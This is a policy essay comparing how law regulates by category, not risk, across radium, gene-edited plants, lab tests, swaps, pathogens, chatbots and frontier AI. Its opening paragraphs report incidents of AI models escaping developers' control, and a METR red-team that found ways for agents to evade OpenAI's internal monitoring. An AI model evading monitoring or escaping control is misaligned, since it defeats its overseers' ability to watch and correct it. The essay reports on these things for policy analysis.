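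No existing rule fitted these incidents well. The models had not gone to a foreign national, so there was no export. The federal review is voluntary and takes place before a developer shares a model with partners. Computer crime law mainly punishes deliberate break-ins, and a developer that loses control of a test usually doesn't intend one. California's reporting duty may not have covered the model mainly responsible in July. The attacked organisations could sue, but that would compensate them only after the damage.

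METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) gives some idea of why these incidents were hard to prevent. Two researchers with good access spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored the AI agents working inside the company. They found serious gaps, including several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. When they started, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. It now monitors every such run for its most capable models. Regulators see less of this part of development than of any other.

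### What companies accept by consent

On 29 September Trump brought the heads of the large AI companies to the White House to sign an accord. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. The one-page document refers vaguely to future laws, and Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

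Two companies soon went further. Anthropic (2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access much like that of its employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI (2026) described agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

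Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is accurate about what they can see, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners and faces penalties if it ignores them, whereas an AI company chooses its evaluators and agrees on the scope of their work.

| Measure | What brings it into play | Does it reach training and internal use? | Can the company refuse? |
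|---|---|---|---|
| Review under Order 14409 | The NSA finds strong hacking ability | Only if the developer offers a model early | Formally, yes |
| Export directive | A foreign national gets access | Only for foreign staff | No |
| Supply-chain designation | The Pentagon distrusts a supplier | No | No |
| Accord of 29 September | The company signs | In principle | Yes |
| Embedded evaluators | The company invites them | Yes, within an agreed scope | Yes |

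The government can impose measures on a company's sales to foreigners or the military without its consent, but it needs the company's permission to inspect its internal work. This supports the view that existing categories determine what the government can compel, because officials had old laws about exports and suppliers but none about training runs.

### A necessary response or a secret licence

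Supporters of the government's actions can point out that Anthropic itself considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to withhold in April. Officials had a warning from a credible source, and waiting months for a new statute would have been reckless if the warning was right. The controls lasted less than three weeks. The government then also restricted a model from Anthropic's main rival, which counts against the theory that it only wanted to hurt Anthropic. Some European lawmakers saw the episode as proof that Washington could switch off technology that Europe depends on. In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Théodore Christakis replied that the episode might reflect a legitimate cybersecurity concern, or an excessive reaction to one, but was not a weapon against allies.

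Critics come from both left and right. The Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democrats, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that a president can now decide in secret which models are released and who gets them first. In its hypothetical example, the government could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic one. It could also approve models from a company in which the president's family had invested while holding back a competitor's, or demand changes to what a model writes before allowing its release.

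*The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the arrangement might be worse than an "FDA for AI", which Londoño also opposes. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and Congress oversees it. Anthropic had no published standard to meet, and it got its models back through private negotiation. Huber complained that screening agencies demand too much proof from people who sell new things, but Anthropic did not know what it would have to prove.

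These two views are compatible, since officials may have faced a real danger and handled it badly. The evidence on the danger is thin because the government has not published its own, but the evidence on procedure is much better, since anyone can see that the framework remained unpublished for months after its completion. Critics have not shown that officials abused the power, and the quick clearance of GPT-5.6 suggests restraint. But a deadline for decisions, written reasons and a right of appeal would not help hackers, so the need for secrecy does not explain why the process lacks them.

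### Preemption and the bills in Congress

The administration has also tried to limit state AI regulation. But Trump's December 2025 order against burdensome state AI laws cannot cancel any of them, because that takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. Order 14409 does not mention preemption, so California's SB 53 still applied to Anthropic throughout the June dispute.

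Several proposals were before Congress in 2026. The Congressional Research Service describes a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would set out frameworks for transparency, assessment and security testing of frontier models. Another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. The Center for American Progress regards the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address problems the Mythos episode exposed. The Center wants any power to restrict a model to be temporary and subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

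The Senate's September draft would let officials block unsafe models and would preempt state rules. It could tighten or loosen regulation, depending on when officials could use the blocking power. If they could block a model only when its developer wanted to release it, the bill would give a proper legal basis to something they already did in June. It could also remove state duties that cover internal use, such as the summaries that large developers must send to California, without any compulsory replacement.

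## What the cases share, where they differ, and which explanations fit

The table compares the eight cases. A thing counts as caught if strict rules applied to it, whether or not it was dangerous.

| Case | Trigger | Caught | Escaped | What exposed the problem | What closed the gap, and how long it took | Did burden follow risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radium | Why someone has the material | Radium in gauges and at licensed sites | Radium in drilling waste | Government measurements | Congress added gauges after 51 years; waste still exempt after 46 | Partly: strict for sources that can kill quickly |
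| Engineered plants | US: plant-pest DNA. EU: method | Orange petunias | Gene-edited mushroom (US) | Two scientists noticed the colour | US reform took 16 years and a court undid it; EU reform applies after 27 | No |
| Medical tests | Who makes the test, and where | 23andMe's kit | Theranos's blood tests | A complaint and an inspection | Inspectors acted after two years; in-house tests still escape review after 50 | Only among devices the FDA reviews |
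| Derivatives | Trading on an exchange | Onion futures | Credit default swaps | AIG's rescue | Dodd-Frank Act, after 10 years | Partly: stricter for goods that traders can corner |
| Pathogens | A name on a list, or federal money | Ebola virus, funded research | Unlisted organisms in private laboratories | A garden hose | Risk-based policy in 2026 for funded work only; the rest still open | Yes, for funded research since July 2026 |
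| Chatbots | Simulated companionship | Companion chatbots | Chatbots inside other services, in several bills | Transcripts and lawsuits | First laws a year after Sewell Setzer's death | Mostly: strictest for minors and suicide |
| Frontier AI laws | Training compute and revenue; in the EU, sale | Large developers | Start-ups with little revenue, distilled models | Warnings from developers and scientists | First state law within three years of ChatGPT | Partly: aimed at catastrophes, but limited by company size |
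| Mythos | Access by foreign nationals | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Training, use by American staff | Amazon's researchers | A letter three days after release, lifted within three weeks; no lasting rule | Disputed, because the government's evidence is secret |

The gaps are only roughly comparable, since some start with the passing of a law and others with a death or a first attempt at reform. But most of the older gaps lasted decades, while legislators acted on chatbots and frontier models within a few years.

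Burden followed risk at least partly in most cases, but usually only after a category had determined what officials could consider. The FDA classifies medical devices by risk but did not apply that system to tests that laboratories developed themselves. Even the 2026 policy on pathogen research covers only laboratories that receive federal money.

The table gives less support to the idea that activities escape regulation because officials can't see them. The Reedley laboratory was hidden, but EPA had studied drilling waste, regulators knew roughly how big the swap market was, and the FDA knew that laboratories were inventing tests. California even wrote duties for internal deployment, which outsiders can hardly see. Visible harm seems to have mattered more than a visible product. Congress regulated swaps after AIG needed a rescue, and states regulated chatbots after parents could show what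 one had written to their child. Drilling waste is still exempt, and a particular cancer is very hard to trace to a particular waste pit.

### Too much regulation, or too little

Writers on risk disagree about whether the law is too hard or too soft on new technology. Huber thought it was too hard, and 25 years later Marchant (2008), in *Lessons for New Technologies*, wrote that the problem had grown worse. Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, argued that federal agencies predictably regulate new technologies too late, when the industry is already strong enough to resist.

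Marchant's examples include food irradiation, which kills bacteria with radiation. The World Health Organization and several American agencies consider it safe, yet the government required a label that, together with activists' campaigns, put buyers off. His evidence on nanotechnology is weaker. Few governments had passed binding rules on it when he wrote, so he pointed to a statement in which 45 groups called for a ban on untested uses. Such calls may frighten investors, but they are not a legal burden. Wansley's examples were fracking, e-cigarettes and self-driving cars, none of which had faced the federal regulation he expected.

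Both accounts can be true because they concern different procedures. A new product that triggers an existing screening or labeling requirement must meet it, whereas one that needs a new rule stays on sale while the agency gathers evidence to justify it. A new technology can also be covered by an existing exemption, as fracking was for its waste.

The petunias and the saliva kit fit this account, and so does frontier developers' early freedom. But resembling a regulated product is not enough to bring something under the same rules. An edited mushroom is much more like an engineered petunia than a petunia is like a plant pest. Theranos's tests did the same job as kits that the FDA reviews, and credit default swaps looked like insurance. None of the three was regulated like the thing it resembled, either because it did not meet a technical trigger or because someone with authority over it had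 decided not to use that authority.

A technology unlike anything in existing law also goes unregulated only until legislators notice it. Congress built a licensing system for nuclear power, and officials restricted funded work on mirror bacteria before anyone had made one. So the account describes a technology's first years fairly well, but it does not predict how long the unregulated period will last.

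### Legal authority and analogy

Officials can use only the powers they have, so they look for ways a new thing resembles something a statute already covers. This explains why USDA treated flowers as possible pests, the FDA used its authority over blood tubes to regulate Theranos, and the Commerce Department treated answers sent over the internet as exports.

In *Structuring Techlaw*, Crootof and Ard (2021) separate several questions that people often confuse when they complain of a gap in the law. It may be unclear whether a law applies at all, as with Fable and the export rules. It may be clear whether a law applies, but the result may defeat the law's purpose, as with the plant-pest rule. Or it may be unclear which institution should decide, as when the FDA and the laboratories disputed whether Congress had left in-house tests to CMS. Crootof and Ard also point out that most existing law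 applies to most new technology. The inventor of a completely new gadget must still obey commercial law when selling it, and is liable for hitting someone with it.

Legal authority explains the options officials had better than it explains their choices. The Office of Thrift Supervision had authority over the whole AIG group and used it badly. The CFTC was asking about swaps when other regulators got Congress to stop it. The FDA believed for decades that it could review laboratories' tests, but when it finally tried, a court disagreed. Officials who badly want to act can sometimes find a usable statute within days, as the Commerce Department did, so a lack of clear authority is sometimes only an excuse for inaction.

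### Waiting for proof

Wansley's explanation starts with federal rulemaking procedure. An agency must publish a proposal, answer serious objections, estimate costs and benefits if the rule is major, and defend the result in court. An agency facing a new technology often lacks the facts for any of this, so it waits. Meanwhile the firms selling the technology grow, form a trade association and hire lobbyists, and the public gets used to the product. Wansley uses the hypothetical example of mobile phones causing cancer, which the evidence does not suggest. Restricting them would have been far easier in 1990, when the United States had about 5.3 million subscribers, than after nearly everyone owned one.

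The swap market fits this explanation well. Regulators left it alone while it grew, and by the time they had proof of the danger, they were already paying for the damage. Laboratory tests fit less well. After 48 years of FDA forbearance, the laboratories had trade groups ready to sue, but they won on the wording of the statute.

Wansley's theory is about agencies writing rules, and it does not fit drilling waste or the newest AI cases. EPA had gathered its evidence on drilling waste and decided that strict rules were not worthwhile. Most AI rules in the United States have not come from agency rulemaking. State legislatures don't have to publish a cost-benefit analysis before they pass a law, and the Commerce Department's letter needed no public comment.

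Even for agencies, the size of the effect is uncertain. Wansley reports that scholars disagree about whether rulemaking has stalled. A study of Interior Department rules found little sign of it, but another scholar disputed the study's methods. Wansley says he cannot prove his claims in general and relies on his three examples.

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, had described a similar trap for society as a whole. Early on, nobody knows enough about a technology's harms to control it well. Later the harms are clear, but too many people depend on the technology to change it easily. *Social Control of Technological Risks* tests this dilemma against some forty years of experience, mostly with environmental and safety risks, and finds it real but often escapable. Rules worked best in three situations:

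- The technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar, as with many air pollutants.
- A few competent organisations ran the technology and had built precautions into it, as with airliners and reactors.
- The danger came from scientific research, where public funders could halt the work.

Radium fits poorly with both Collingridge's argument and this revision of it. Scientists have long understood how radium harms people, and regulators control it closely in laboratories, so ignorance can't explain the loose rules for waste. Pathogen research fits the third situation almost exactly, because officials gained control over it through grants and have no control over research done without them.

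Frontier AI combines features of all three. Its worst harms are poorly understood, which makes control harder. Only a few companies can train the largest models, and they need huge data centres to do it, which makes them easier to supervise. Some of the danger may arise in the laboratory before release, as critics feared with genetic engineering in the 1970s. Scientists halted that work until they had assessed the risks and agreed on safety rules. But private investors pay for most frontier AI, so governments can't halt it by withholding grants.

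*Social Control of Technological Risks* also lists AI among technologies with names so broad that rules aimed at the name are likely to cover both too much and too little. Defining frontier models by training compute is one way to avoid that mistake, although it has its own problems.

Wansley proposes letting agencies impose a temporary moratorium on a plausibly dangerous technology while they run randomised experiments. This could work for some chatbot features. Georgia and California require reminders for minors at different intervals, but comparing them would reveal little because the states differ in many other ways. An agency could instead assign reminder schedules at random and measure how users respond. Wansley accepts that experiments may be impossible or unethical for catastrophic risks, so the proposal would not help with a model that escapes its developer's control.

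He also warns that states may compete to offer the weakest rules. That has not happened with frontier AI so far. New York set a shorter deadline than California for reporting incidents, and Illinois added audits. But the three laws are so similar that they test only one basic approach.

### Organised interests

Interest-group theory predicts that a few companies with a lot at stake will organise better than millions of people who each have a little at stake. In Crootof and Ard's example, experts recognised the health risk of leaded petrol in the 1920s, but industry lobbyists held off regulation for more than 50 years. By contrast, Congress passed a law on deepfakes about a year after they became widely known. Politicians were among the likely victims, which may explain the speed, though the law only required intelligence officials to tell congressional committees about foreign deepfakes aimed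 at American politics.

The theory also predicts that mistaken restrictions will be corrected sooner than failures to regulate. The maker of a wrongly restricted product has a strong reason to fight, while the people harmed by a product the law wrongly leaves alone may be scattered and may not know why they are ill. Most of the cases fit this prediction. Westhoff got its petunias back on sale in under four years, and Anthropic got Fable back in 19 days, while drilling waste and in-house tests have kept their exemptions for about half a century. The ban on onion futures, in place since 1958, is an exception, perhaps because nobody would gain enough from repeal to pay for the campaign.

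A stronger version of the theory says that large companies use regulation to shut out smaller rivals. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to restrain them. The state laws on frontier AI support only part of this theory. Their duties closely follow what the leading developers were already doing, as one would expect if those companies had shaped the rules, but small rivals are mostly exempt, so the laws do little to shut them out.

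The theory's weakness is that it can explain any result afterwards, because one can always say the winner was better organised. Direct evidence of influence is more useful, and there is some for chatbots. Google supported three of the bills with the exemption and suggested changes at a hearing. Some cases went against well-funded companies. Anthropic could not stop the export letter, and 23andMe could not keep its health reports on sale.

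### Victims and public fear

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can remember an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), contrasts air crashes, which get a lot of attention, with heat waves, which get little. He adds that people may focus on how terrible an outcome would be and neglect how unlikely it is. Earlier, he and the economist Timur Kuran had described how alarm can spread through what they called an availability cascade, in which one person's alarm gives others an example to remember, they talk about it too, and officials come under pressure to act. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues studied a related process, in which a whole technology acquires a stigma.

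Marchant describes a case in which the injuries stayed the same but the product's category changed. Dozens of people in Germany reported breathing problems after using a bathroom cleaner called Magic Nano, and several went to hospital. Newspapers around the world warned about nanotechnology, and some groups wanted a moratorium on all of it. Days later the German government announced that the cleaner contained no nanotechnology, and the alarm stopped. So the public, like the law, may respond more to what kind of thing caused a harm than to the harm itself.

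Nuclear power shows how large the resulting mismatch can be. *Social Control of Technological Risks* estimates that the Chernobyl disaster killed about 35 people quickly and will kill about 4,000 more through cancer. It also estimates that pollution from coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 Americans in 2010. Three disasters on Chernobyl's scale in the United States that year would have killed slightly fewer people. The comparison leaves out the evacuations and the abandoned land, and reactors elsewhere may have a good record partly because the rules are strict. It still suggests that coal was regulated too lightly for its risk, probably because its victims die one at a time of common diseases.

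Named victims best explain the timing of chatbot laws. They don't explain why officials destroyed the petunias, which had hurt nobody and which the officials' own advisers thought posed almost no danger. Reedley is a harder case for the theory that public alarm drives regulation. The discovery of a secret laboratory with vials labelled "HIV" was very frightening news, yet four years later Congress had not passed a law on private laboratories. The radium case is mixed, because people fear radiation but may associate it with reactors rather than gas wells.

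Fear can also divide people before they have thought much about a risk. Wansley cites an experiment on nanotechnology by the law professor Dan Kahan and colleagues. People who knew almost nothing about the technology did not divide along cultural lines. Among others who had read two paragraphs on its risks and benefits, 86% of those with hierarchical and individualist values thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 23% of those with egalitarian and communitarian values. Wansley infers that a new technology may have no political meaning for a short period. Chatbot safety seemed to be in such a period in 2026, when states run by either party passed similar laws.

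### Whether computing feels like something to regulate

The thought experiment about companies breeding new organisms illustrates another explanation, that AI has so few rules because it runs on computers. On this view, people don't need a permit to publish a blog post, and a law about multiplying numbers sounds both impossible to enforce and oppressive. Software also seems unreal to people, even when its results move money and machines.

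One reply is that banks also run on computers and face some of the heaviest regulation. Another is that AI is new. Many industries that are now tightly regulated had few rules in the eighteenth century, and serious laws on social media took about 20 years to arrive. Legislatures are slow, and their members may know little about the internet.

The cases favour the replies. Swaps are only promises about numbers, and Congress regulated them once they had done enough damage. Tubes of blood and freezers full of pathogens are physical objects, but they escaped regulation. Congress has also regulated computing too broadly. In the 1980s it passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against hacking. Decades later the government argued that a police officer had committed a crime under the act by using a licence-plate database for personal reasons, although he was allowed to log in. In 2021 the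 Supreme Court rejected that reading 6–3, partly because it would have made criminals of millions of people who break the rules of a website or an employer.

A feeling that software is harmless may well have slowed legislators down. Export law offers some support for this explanation, because it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. But the feeling can't explain why legislators then regulated chatbots and frontier models faster than they regulated in-house blood tests.

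### The case for categories

Categories can cause errors, but they also have advantages, and a law that tried to follow risk directly would lose some of those advantages.

Categories tell people in advance what the law requires. Most drivers would rather have a posted speed limit than a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. Dickinson notes that Montana tried such a ban between 1995 and 1998. The select agent list and the training-compute threshold give biologists and AI developers the same kind of notice, but they also give it to anyone who wants to avoid the law.

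A clear category also helps officials treat people equally. In June 2026 Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request, and no published standard existed for judging whether the difference was fair. But a category guarantees equal treatment only among its members. An American appeals court held in 1989 that "reasoned decision making requires treating like cases alike", and Marchant cites the ruling to argue that regulators should not treat a product more strictly because of how it was made. He wants to free engineered crops from special burdens, but the same principle would also support stricter rules, such as the FDA's attempt to review laboratories' tests like everyone else's.

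Categories are also cheap to enforce. Suppose 10 of a country's 1,000 private laboratories are dangerous. Full risk assessments cost $50,000 per laboratory and find all 10. Checking each laboratory's inventory against a list costs $500 and finds eight. The assessments therefore cost $49.5 million more, or about $25 million for each of the two additional laboratories they find. For most hazards, the government could save more lives by spending that money elsewhere, so the list is the better rule. But if one of the two missed laboratories could start a pandemic, the full assessments would be well worth the extra money. Categories therefore make most sense where a missed case does limited damage.

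Limits on officials matter even to people who want stricter rules. Under the precautionary principle, officials may restrict a thing before anyone has proved it harmful. Marchant describes how Norway used the principle to ban corn flakes with added vitamins, and France to ban caffeinated energy drinks, before courts overturned the bans. Sunstein objects that every choice carries some risk, including doing nothing, so the strong version of the principle forbids every option. A country that gives up nuclear power to be safe may burn more coal. A statute that told officials to regulate risk would leave them to choose which risks to compare, but with a category, at least part of that choice is made in public.

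Dickinson also defends doing less, but for a different reason. General law already applies to everyone, so legislators don't need a new category for each invention. When elevators were new, courts judged accidents by the ordinary duty of reasonable care. Legislators added detailed rules anyway, and Minnesota required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Dickinson argues that courts can deal with AI in the same way. If a company learns that its chatbot is making false and damaging claims about someone and does nothing, existing defamation law covers it.

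This defence conflicts with some of the others. A "reasonable care" standard gives people much less notice of what the law requires than a numerical rule does, and judges apply it after the event. Dickinson accepts that precise rules are clearer, but prefers general standards where technology changes quickly, because precise rules go out of date and are hard to replace.

*Who Should Regulate Disruptive Technology?* (Kołacz, Quintavalla and Yalnazov, 2019) proposes dividing regulation between courts and legislatures according to how foreseeable a technology's harms are. Courts learn facts easily because the people in a lawsuit bring the evidence. They suit self-driving cars, where the harm is known and only the likelihood of a crash is in doubt. Legislatures can fund forecasts and weigh voters' preferences, so they should deal with technologies whose harms nobody can foresee; the paper's example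 is 3D printing. On this test, courts suit chatbots better than they suit frontier models.

Huber was as doubtful about courts as about screening. In a chapter of the National Academy of Engineering's *Regressive Incentives* (1986), a book on technological hazards, he argued that lawyers paid only if they win prefer lurid cases about unfamiliar technology. A vaccine maker may have to pay one injured child even though its vaccine has saved many others, and if it stops selling the vaccine, more children fall ill. Courts may therefore have the same bias towards the new and the frightening that critics find in legislatures.

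Wansley lists practical limits on lawsuits. Victims may be too scattered to sue, or may fall ill decades later and be unable to prove the cause. A company can plead that nobody could have foreseen the harm, and insurers avoid risks they can't estimate. The chatbot cases avoid most of these problems, because each family has a transcript and a company to sue. Drilling waste cases face nearly all of them. Frontier AI adds another, because a start-up with little revenue could not pay for a catastrophe even if a court found it clearly at fault.
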